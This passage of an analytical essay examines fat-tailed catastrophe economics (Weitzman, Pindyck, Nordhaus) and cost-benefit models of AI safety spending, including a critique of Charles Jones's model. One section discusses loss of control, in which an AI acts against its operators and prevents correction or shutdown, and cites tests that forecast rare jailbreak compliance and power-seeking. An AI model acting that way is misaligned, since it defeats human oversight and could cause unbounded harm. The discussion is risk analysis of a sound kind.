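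The tail probabilities also depend on how analysts combine their evidence. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objected that Weitzman had averaged the upper percentiles of 22 climate studies. If the studies contain independent evidence, an analyst should combine the whole distributions first, which puts less probability at the extremes. Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009). He regarded the studies as rival models, not as repeated observations from the same model, and said he would find the numbers disturbing even if Nordhaus's method cut the chance of extreme warming from 5 percent to 2 percent. They were arguing about a probability, as Pindyck thought they should, so neither side could settle the dispute by establishing that the tail was fat.

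### How much depends on the cap

Pindyck also capped marginal utility, which makes the expected value finite. Weitzman replied in 2011 that infinity was "a side show" and that the real problem was a lack of robustness. An economist can replace infinity with a large finite number by changing the utility function, cutting off the distribution or putting a floor under consumption, but the size of that number may depend on obscure details of how the economist does it.

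Pindyck's model lets us check this. The next table gives the value today of one guaranteed unit of future consumption, as in his own calculations, with his cap of 15°C and with two much higher caps. Marginal utility stops rising at the cap, with no extra jump.

| Consumption left at the cap | Exponential, η = 2 | Pareto, η = 2 | Exponential, η = 3 | Pareto, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (warming of 15°C) | 13 | 17 | 78 | 182 |
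| 1% (100°C) | 13 | 63 | 79 | about 3,900 |
| 0.1% (1,000°C) | 13 | 298 | 79 | about 180,000 |

Under the exponential distribution, raising the cap makes little difference once it is above 15°C. Under the Pareto distribution, the value keeps rising with the cap, and with η at 3 it rises a thousandfold between the first row and the last. Weitzman is therefore right that a cap does not by itself make the tail harmless. The cap must also be low, which is a strong assumption about how bad things can get.

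Willingness to pay to remove all warming is less sensitive, since nobody can pay more than 100 percent. With η at 3 and consumption floored at the three levels in the table, it is 76, 87 and 94 percent under the Pareto distribution, and about 72 percent under the exponential. All of these figures are far too high to guide policy, because the damage function is so harsh.

Weitzman illustrated the difficulty with the value of a statistical life, which he had equated with about 200 years of average income. At 800 parts per million, his Pareto distribution gives about a 1-in-20 chance of warming of 10°C or more, which he treated, for the sake of argument, as the death of humanity. Multiplying that chance by 200 years values the risk at about ten years of income per person. With the normal distribution, which gives a probability of 0.64 percent, the figure would be a little over one year. He listed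 reasons to distrust the result: the disaster would happen centuries from now, which lowers its value today, and the death of everyone is presumably worse than the sum of individual deaths, which raises it. In his earlier reply to Nordhaus, he had called the missing number something like "the value of statistical civilization."

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted the criticisms of the dismal theorem into three groups and found only one of them convincing. Some critics had said that the theorem is irrelevant to cost-benefit analysis because it concerns only the first sure unit of consumption sent into the future. Even if that unit is infinitely valuable, they argued, the best total amount to send is less than everything people have. Millner replied that this assumes a sure transfer is possible, which is unrealistic for climate policy, and he showed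 that a result like Weitzman's can hold for the policies themselves. Suppose that at high temperatures consumption falls in proportion to T^(−γ) and the probability density of temperature falls in proportion to T^(−g). Expected welfare is then finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

The condition holds in Pindyck's example, where γ is 1, η is 2 and g is 7/3, so willingness to pay stays below 100 percent. With γ at 2, as in Nordhaus's model, and g at 2, as in Roe and Baker's model of climate feedbacks, the condition holds only if η is below 1.5. With the steeper damages that Weitzman preferred, where γ is about 6.7, η would have to be below 1.15. Pindyck's usual range for η starts at 1.5, so the condition fails throughout that range in both of these cases.

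Millner also rejected the criticism that the tail may not be fat, but he accepted Pindyck's criticism that marginal utility should not rise without limit. He replaced the usual utility formula with a more general one that keeps marginal utility finite at zero consumption, roughly as if everyone had a small reserve to fall back on. For a plausible range of parameters, the best policy then depended relatively little on the tail. But he did not think this settled how a society should value a catastrophe. He showed that even if every individual's utility has a lower limit, a social measure that combines many people's different preferences may have none, because the most risk-averse people can dominate it even if they are a tiny share of the population.

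### When tails dominate

Nordhaus approached the same question more practically, by checking whether the best policy converges as the analyst includes rarer events. His example was a building code that sets a minimum distance from an earthquake fault. Planners might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent annual chance, and arrive at a distance of 100 metres. They then repeat the calculation with a cutoff of 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. If the distance barely changes, the tail is irrelevant. If it changes a good deal but converges, Nordhaus called this weak tail dominance. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, no best policy exists. He called this strong tail dominance, and the dismal theorem is an example of it.

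Nordhaus argued that strong dominance requires marginal utility to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of very low consumption to fall more slowly than marginal utility rises. He thought the first condition unrealistic. It implies that society would pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the chance of impact, even at one in 10^20.

He tested the second condition using economic data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15 percent in about 11 percent of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1 percent. A Pareto distribution fitted to these declines had an exponent of about 4.2. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply, because that would require η to be at least 4.

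The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. For declines of more than 70 percent, the exponent was only about 2.4. Nordhaus also set the critical value of η one too high. He used the exponent plus one, but his exponents describe cumulative probabilities, for which the critical value is the exponent itself. That makes the critical value about 2.4, well within the usual range for η. But the most extreme observations all come from one country, Liberia, so neither figure is a good guide to how the world economy would behave in a global catastrophe.

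In Nordhaus's framework, policy must also be able to affect the tail. If the worst asteroid impacts are so large that nothing could prevent them, they have no bearing on how much to spend on asteroid defence, however fat the tail. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011) concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

A simulation study suggests that climate change is a case of weak dominance. *A tale of tails* (Pycroft, Vergano and colleagues, 2011) tested thin, intermediate and fat tails for climate sensitivity and for the exponent of the damage function in an integrated assessment model. Changing the tail of climate sensitivity raised the average social cost of carbon by 29 to 85 percent, depending on the shape. Changing only the damage exponent had a smaller effect, from a 7 percent fall to a 12 percent rise.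 The higher percentiles rose more than the average. An 85 percent increase would justify a much higher carbon tax, but it is far from a willingness to pay everything, and it is of the same order as the 40 percent that Pindyck found in his survey of experts.

Unlikely outcomes can contribute much of an estimate's value even when the tail is thin. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributed around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to the tail. He noted that the IPCC uses "extremely unlikely" for probabilities of up to 5 percent, a range that would also include most events people insure against, such as car crashes. So the tail can contribute much of the total even if its exact shape matters little.

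### Learning about large events from small ones

The shape of a tail is most useful where small events are common and large ones happen in the same way, as with asteroid impacts. Small rocks hit the atmosphere all the time, larger ones hit rarely, and nobody has recorded an impact large enough to end civilization. But if impacts become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in size, astronomers can estimate that factor from small and medium impacts and calculate the rate of large ones.

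Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 impacts a century exceed a certain size, and that impacts ten times as large are 100 times as rare. An impact a hundred times as large then happens about once in 1,000 years. If the factor is 50 instead of 100, it happens about once in 250 years. The estimate depends on this factor, which sets the slope of the tail, and assumes that the slope stays the same at sizes nobody has observed. Astronomers can check this assumption for asteroids because they can also track the large objects. That knowledge is why Weitzman worried less about asteroids than about the climate.

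Seismologists use the same method for earthquakes. They use the Gutenberg-Richter law, log₁₀ N = a − bm, where N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more. When b is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each additional point of magnitude. A smaller b means large earthquakes are more common relative to small ones.

Many harms from AI also vary in size. A fraud can cost one person $100 or a bank $100 million, a cyberattack can disable one office or a whole power grid, and an accident can injure one person or thousands. If these harms followed a stable pattern, analysts could estimate the rate of very large ones from the small ones.

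The available incident records are not yet good enough to estimate the slope of the tail. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that the Stanford AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It considers these counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to report incidents and the law requires reports only of very serious cases. If small incidents go unreported more often than large ones, the records will also make the tail look fatter than it is, because large incidents will seem more common relative to small ones than they are.

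Measuring the size of AI incidents is harder than counting them. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that rates the severity of about 1,500 incidents from 1 to 5. These ratings only rank the incidents. A 4 is worse than a 2, but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad, so the ratings cannot be used to estimate the slope of the tail, as dollars or deaths could. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found that several AI models could rate severity about as consistently as people agreed with each other. That makes it easier to rate more incidents, but the ratings would still only rank them.

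The distribution is also changing as people try to measure it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, reports that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses are growing. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if companies do little to control extreme risks. Insurers would need to know if that happened, because one huge loss could exceed the premiums from all their other policies, and selling more policies would make matters worse. But a tail slope estimated from 2025 incidents describes that year's AI systems and users, and may not hold for later ones.

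### Evidence from testing AI models

Laboratory tests avoid some of these problems because researchers can repeat them thousands of times, but they still have limits when the behaviour is rare. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that direct tests cannot precisely estimate the probability of the most severe behaviours.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used the shape of the tail to predict failures in samples larger than the ones it tested. A chatbot that nearly always refuses to explain how to make a dangerous chemical may comply once in many thousands of tries, and some questions work better than others. The researchers estimated each question's probability of success in samples of 100 to 1,000 questions. They then transformed the probabilities to a scale on which the highest ones should fall on a straight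 line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. They fitted the line to the ten most successful questions and extended it to predict the highest probability of success among 10,000 to 90,000 questions.

The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A bell curve fitted to the transformed probabilities of all the questions gave predictions that were too low 72 percent of the time, so a developer who relied on it would have been falsely reassured much more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar method on 7,725 harmful requests, with 30 percent of them as the sample and the rest as the test.

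Jones and colleagues assumed that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions users will ask. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) shows what can happen when that assumption fails. Wang gave 10,000 factual questions to 21 openly available AI models and scored each error on a scale that runs up to 4, for a confident fabrication. He then used the Gutenberg-Richter law from seismology to estimate b for each model. Two models were both wrong 58.6 percent of the time but had b values of 0.66 and 1.12, so the model with the lower b made a larger share of serious errors, a difference in the tail that the overall error rate does not capture.

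Wang also used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models only roughly (rank correlation 0.44), and they were too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. Hard questions made errors more common at every level of severity, which nobody could have learned from the easy questions alone.

This is a preprint by a single author, and it measures how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it does. The AI models that scored most of the answers agreed with each other only moderately. Wang also found that the relationship between a model's size and its tail reversed when he changed where the tail begins. Still, the failed prediction is a useful warning, because predicting AI catastrophes from today's incidents involves a much larger change of conditions than going from easy questions to hard ones.

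### Why loss of control may be different

Fraud can cause larger losses by reaching more victims, and a cyberattack by reaching more computers. Loss of control over a very capable AI system, meaning that people can no longer correct it or shut it down, may not grow out of small incidents in this way. When a system misbehaves today, the harm stays small partly because people can usually stop it. A system that could prevent them from doing so would remove that limit, so we may not be able to estimate how much harm it could cause from records of small incidents.

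Small incidents may still help estimate part of the risk. For a loss of control to become a catastrophe, a system has to act against its operators, the safeguards have to fail, and people have to be unable to recover. Tests can provide evidence about how often systems act against their operators, and Jones and colleagues included power-seeking actions among the behaviours they tried to forecast. But a count of attempts that people stopped does not show how often a more capable system would succeed, or whether anyone could undo the damage.

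Extinction also differs from fraud and warming in that it either happens or does not. Weitzman's statistical argument needs an outcome that can always get worse, such as temperature, so that uncertainty about its spread can make the extremes more likely. Uncertainty about the probability of a single yes-or-no event averages out. If a person thinks there is an equal chance that the probability of extinction is 1 percent or 9 percent, expected utility treats it as 5 percent, and the shape of a tail does not change the result. The value of what would be lost remains uncertain, but that uncertainty concerns the cap.

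The shape of the tail helps when analysts estimate the rate of large events from smaller ones, provided that the events share a cause and a scale of measurement and that conditions stay similar. It also matters when losses keep getting worse well beyond the threshold for catastrophe and policy can reduce them. It adds little when the threshold is near the middle of the forecast, and nothing when the danger is a single event whose probability people have to judge directly, such as extinction from loss of control.

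## Does spending on AI safety pass a cost-benefit test without a fat tail?

For a yes-or-no danger such as extinction, a cost-benefit analyst needs a probability, a loss and a cost of prevention. Pindyck thought these three numbers should decide climate policy too. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied this approach to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He assumed that companies will build advanced AI and asked what share of national income people should spend on making it less likely to kill everyone.

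Jones started from a $10 million value of a statistical life, which makes removing a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000. That is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger falls sometime in the next twenty years, people could spread the payment out and give up about 5 percent of GDP a year. But that figure assumes the spending removes the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do. The right amount to spend depends on how much risk the money removes, and he built a model to estimate that amount.

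### The three factors

The model follows one representative person with income y, who spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of a period of T years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors go on to enjoy a future lifetime utility of V, which the person discounts by a factor β. The person chooses x to maximize

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) βV

An extra dollar of safety spending costs u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. It also raises the chance of survival by −δ′(x), and survival is worth βV. At the best level of spending the two sides balance:

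u′(c) = −δ′(x) βV

Jones uses the same utility formula as Pindyck and Weitzman, with risk aversion of 2, but adds a constant so that being alive is worth a fixed amount more than being dead. This makes the most anyone can lose finite, so Weitzman's infinity cannot arise. The person in his model is also selfish and puts no value on future generations.

To make the condition easier to use, Jones rewrites it in terms of an elasticity, ε, which is the percentage fall in risk that results from 1 percent more spending. In symbols, ε = −δ′(x)x/δ(x). Multiplying both sides of the condition by x and then dividing by u′(c)c gives

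s/(1 − s) = ε × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c)

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, so the left side is safety spending divided by consumption.

On the right side, ε measures the effectiveness of spending. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. The risk to be reduced is δ(x), for which he uses 1 percent, a figure well below the median answers in the survey of AI researchers he cites. The last factor is the value of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Dividing $10 million by $56,000, American consumption per person in 2023, gives about 180, close to the 200 years of income that Weitzman used. Multiplying the three gives

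0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk could be optimal. The estimate is a product of several factors, so if the spending is a tenth as effective, the estimate is a tenth as large.

### The calibrated results

In reality the elasticity is not a constant, because it depends on how much people already spend. Jones therefore specified how risk falls with spending:

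δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

The risk with no spending is δ₀, and φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove. The constant a sets how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones chose a based on ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety.

At baseline the risk is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and the danger arrives after 10 years. Jones said in a later talk that, with these values, spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. He also reduced the value of life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption, because a typical 40-year-old will have only 30 years left when the danger arrives and people discount the future by 1 percent a year.

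The table shows the optimal spending he reported, as a share of GDP in every year of the period, and the risk that remains.

| Change from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP | Remaining extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
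| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of life is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Modest weight on future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share of GDP to spend on AI safety can fall as spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk, the best share is lower than at baseline, because less risk is left for further spending to remove.

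Jones was guessing at most of these inputs, so he also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable fraction from 0 to 100 percent, ξ from 0 to 99 percent, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he let the risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent, and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13 percent.

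The model recommends zero when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. At x = 0, another unit of spending lowers the risk by aφδ₀, so nobody should spend anything if

u′(y) > aφδ₀βV

Under Jones's definitions, a equals −T ln(1 − ξ), which is roughly ξT when ξ is small. Dividing both sides by u′(y) then gives his condition for zero spending:

ξT × W < 1, where W = φδ₀βV/u′(y)

W is the willingness to pay to remove all the removable risk. At baseline it is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's income, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 and some spending is worthwhile. If spending is one-fifth as effective, the left side falls to 0.6 and the best amount is zero. The best amount is also zero if the risk is 0.1%, because the left side is then 0.3.

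Jones published the paper as a book chapter later in 2025. The chapter's abstract has the same headline figures, and the main change is that the danger might arrive in "the next decade or two" rather than "the next decade". In an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones again gave an average of slightly more than 8 percent and zero spending in about a third of the simulations.

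### A mismatch in the units

These shares of GDP look too high for the assumptions behind them. At baseline, people give up 15.8 percent of their income every year for ten years, or about $88,000 per person with consumption of $56,000. In return, the chance of extinction falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even removing all of the half of the risk that can be removed would be worth only $50,000. By the arithmetic Jones used to introduce the problem, the baseline policy costs more than twice what it is worth.

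The reason appears to be that the model mixes two units of time. Income covers the whole ten-year period, since Jones treats one year's GDP as a tenth of it, but he measures the value of life in years of consumption. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth only 18 ten-year periods of it, so using 180 makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. Putting his adjusted figure of about 120 years into his equation reproduces the published 15.8 percent, while putting in the equivalent 12 periods gives zero.

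When the units match, the condition for zero spending does not depend on T. A year's income buys roughly a fraction ξ of the removable risk, and removing all of that risk is worth W years of income, so spending is worthwhile only if ξW is more than 1. At baseline ξW is 0.3, or about 0.4 without the approximation, so each dollar buys less than 50 cents' worth of safety.

With this correction, the best amount to spend is zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 2.7 percent of GDP. By a rough calculation, it would be zero in about 85 percent of the simulations, instead of 33 percent. The rough estimate of 1.8 percent, or about $1,000 per person, is a share of one year's consumption, so over a decade it falls to about 0.18 percent a year. It stays above zero because a constant elasticity makes the first dollars extremely effective, whereas in the full model they are barely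 more effective than later ones.

After the correction, safety spending is still worthwhile in Jones's model if the risk of extinction exceeds about 2.4 percent, given his other baseline assumptions. The value of life and the risk enter his equation only as a product, so his published spending shares are right for risks ten times as high as the ones he stated. Optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP at a 10 percent chance of extinction and 8.3 percent at a 5 percent chance. His model therefore unintentionally supports Pindyck's view. It has no fat tail, yet optimal spending rises from zero to about 8 percent of GDP as the probability rises from 1 to 5 percent.

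### What would the money buy?

The other crucial input is effectiveness, or how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. No one has data on this, so Jones assumed it. In his 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he called the simple value-of-life calculation incomplete because it leaves out effectiveness, though he thought the intuition was correct. He also said it was easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion a year.

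Over ten years the spending would total $1 trillion. The lives of about 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, are worth $3,400 trillion, so the spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. This calculation ignores discounting and the benefits to other countries. Jones's baseline assumptions imply a reduction of only about 0.01 points, but they rest on no evidence. The spending would pass a cost-benefit test if the first trillion dollars were three or four times as effective as he assumed.

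Current spending is far below any of these amounts. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column, reports an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. The estimate is based on grant databases, which probably miss much of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Even so, the first extra billion dollars may do more good than an average dollar in a program that costs several percent of GDP. Jones's formula does not capture this because it makes the first billion hardly more productive than the next.

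Economists who have since modeled safety research in more detail have had the same problem. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk, so he uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He studies a regulator who wants to limit both the monthly risk of losing control of AI and the delay in developing it. In his scenario, an AI company that devotes all its computing power to safety halves the danger every 2.9 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as that, no policy can keep both the monthly risk and the delay within the regulator's limits. A regulator would have to set the limits without knowing whether safety research is productive enough to meet them.

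Safety spending may also be hard to distinguish from a decision about how intensively to develop AI. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised this question when he discussed Jones's paper at a conference. In his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he points out that most of the risk-reduction proposals in a 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues have implications for AI development. He also notes that all investment in AI came to about 1 percent of US GDP. Under Jones's published baseline, society would therefore spend roughly 16 times as much on safety as it spent on AI itself. It is hard to picture that much money going to extra research while the industry otherwise carries on as before.

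Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats safety research and AI development as competing for the same chips. Computing power for safety must come either from customers, who lose services, or from capability research, which slows development. Outsiders also have difficulty telling safety research from capability research, and genuine safety research can make models more capable. Gan finds that a regulator who fixes the share of computing power for safety before learning how productive the research is loses little in most of the cases he tests, but not when safety work also advances capability.

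When firms compete, extra money could raise the risk of disaster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on how many firms are racing. In Jones's model, more spending can only reduce the risk, because it goes directly into δ(x) and no firm decides how to use it.

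Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because it expects the others to race anyway and thinks it may be safer than they are. He has suggested taxing AI chips to fund safety research. The tax could also slow development, so it might reduce risk even if the research achieved little, but his model includes only the research.

### How good is the Covid-19 comparison?

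Jones introduced his argument with the pandemic, when the United States lost about 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so he suggested that a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues estimated that society would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

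He admitted that the comparison has many limits. The pandemic was short, and little suggests that a 4 percent loss was the right response. Lashkari added that Covid-19 killed identifiable people and that the costs of avoiding it were well defined. He said AI risk is more speculative, and nobody is sure what the investment would consist of. People who stayed at home in 2020 knew roughly how that protected them. They also gave up the 4 percent once, while Jones's baseline calls for 15.8 percent every year for a decade.

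Lashkari thought climate change might be a better parallel, since it also threatens a future catastrophe, though a more concrete one with more predictable trends. He put the share that the United States spends on preventing climate damage at about 0.6 to 1.2 percent, close to the 1 percent floor that Jones proposes for AI. But a country's spending on a comparable threat only shows what voters have accepted, which may or may not be enough.

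The value of a statistical life is also a poor measure of some AI catastrophes. Lashkari listed mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of meaningful work as disasters that might not kill anyone. The $10 million figure does not measure the harm from any of these. He also questioned whether human extinction is only the sum of everyone's deaths. Weitzman had raised the same question about the end of civilization.

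*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects to a different assumption in work such as Jones's, that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people. It argues that such work doesn't consider what incentives the AI would have to harm or help them. If this argument succeeded, it would lower δ₀, the risk before any spending, and reduce the benefit of safety research in proportion.

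### The same test under government rules

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion to Jones in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* by applying the cost-benefit rules that US agencies already use. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together.

They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risks over the next hundred years at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17 percent. That is 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. Killing 5 billion people would mean killing at least five ninths of the world's population, so the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in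 the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Their proposed measures include vaccine prototypes, better laboratory safety, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is about a twentieth of the risk.

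The calculation has four steps:

1. A reduction of 0.1 points in the chance of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 percent a year, its present value is $646 billion.

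The benefit exceeds the cost by more than 60 percent, although the authors counted only American lives and deliberately chose a low value of life and a high discount rate. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider a better estimate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

Shulman and Thornley did not measure the 0.1-point reduction, just as Jones did not measure ξ. They support it with a thought experiment about a large set of worlds that fit the available evidence about ours. They find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand of these worlds. On Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.005 points, a twentieth of their figure. That difference, far more than any difference in the value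 of life, explains why their package passes the cost-benefit test and Jones's corrected baseline fails.

Of the roughly $320 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley itemize, about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Part of their case needs no forecast of an unprecedented disaster, because pandemics like Covid-19 happen about once a century. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost per year. There has been no comparable AI catastrophe on which to base a similar estimate for AI safety spending.

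By their method, with the low value of life and the 7 percent discount rate, the $10 billion for AI safety is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of a 10 percent risk from AI per century comes to about 1 percent per decade, so the spending would have to remove only about one part in 650 of that risk. That is a low bar for a modest program, provided that the research does not speed up dangerous AI development. If it did and so raised the risk, the program would not be worthwhile at any value of life.

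Ord's figure for AI covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, which might include outcomes that most people survive. Shulman and Thornley treat it as a risk of mass death, so their estimate of the benefits may be somewhat too high for AI. But they also leave out smaller disasters and the lives of people in other countries, which lowers the estimate. Under their conservative assumptions, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a coalition of countries could afford it by sharing the cost.

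### Weight on future people

Neither case relies on the welfare of people who have not been born. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80 percent of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025. The benefit to those people alone is still about $517 billion, well above the cost.

In an extension, Jones supposed that the person in the model also cares about one future generation, as large as the present one, whose members each have a life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old today. This triples the value of survival and raises optimal spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. In the simulations, average spending rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent, and the share of runs with zero spending falls from 33 to 15 percent. With the units corrected, a selfish person facing a 1 percent risk would spend nothing, while a person who cared about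 one future generation would spend about 2.7 percent of GDP every year.

A weight of one generation is small compared with what some philosophers would assign. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, V becomes so large that almost any reduction in risk is worth almost any sacrifice. Weitzman's theorem leads to a similar conclusion through the value of consumption to people close to starvation. In both cases the answer depends on how large a loss the analyst allows, and limiting how much future people count works much like Pindyck's cap.

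Shulman and Thornley reject such a policy for governments because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and a democracy could not sustain it. They think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much. They also think governments should fund measures that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization after a disaster, to the extent that present citizens are willing to pay for them.

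## How likely must catastrophe be to justify slowing AI?

In Jones's spending model, the only cost of reducing the risk is money. Slowing or stopping AI also means giving up the benefits AI would have provided in the meantime, which might include much faster growth and longer lives. The break-even probability of catastrophe is therefore different for a slowdown and depends heavily on how much those benefits are worth.

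Two years before the spending model, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a fraction g, which he set at 10 percent, and has a probability δ of killing everyone. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

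δ × v ≤ g

The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the growth gained. Jones put the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6. The largest acceptable risk is then about 1.7 percent a year.

As people get richer, v rises, because extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying. They should stop using the AI when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 if the risk is 1 percent a year. At that risk, people with log utility (risk aversion, η, of 1) would use the AI for 40 years, until they were 55 times as rich, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction over that time. With η at 2, they would stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having accepted a 4 percent chance. If the risk is 2 percent a year, they should never start, even with log utility.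 Jones admitted that he had made up both probabilities, and the difference between them is much smaller than the disagreement among experts.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. With η at 2, v is only 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much as the average American, so that person would accept a risk of up to 4 percent a year.

### A single gamble

In Jones's second model, the danger is a one-time event. When people launch the AI, it either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 2 percent to 10 percent a year forever. The alternative is never to launch it. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting. In two of the columns, AI also cuts the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In the last two, it immediately makes consumption infinite.

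| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The first column falls steeply because utility has a ceiling when η is above 1. If we set today's consumption at 1, Jones's utility function with η at 2 is 7 − 1/c. Utility today is 6, and even infinite consumption can raise it only to 7. Someone whose consumption would otherwise never change should therefore accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of death in exchange for infinite consumption. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually deliver much of that gain, which cuts the acceptable risk in half, to 7.1 percent.

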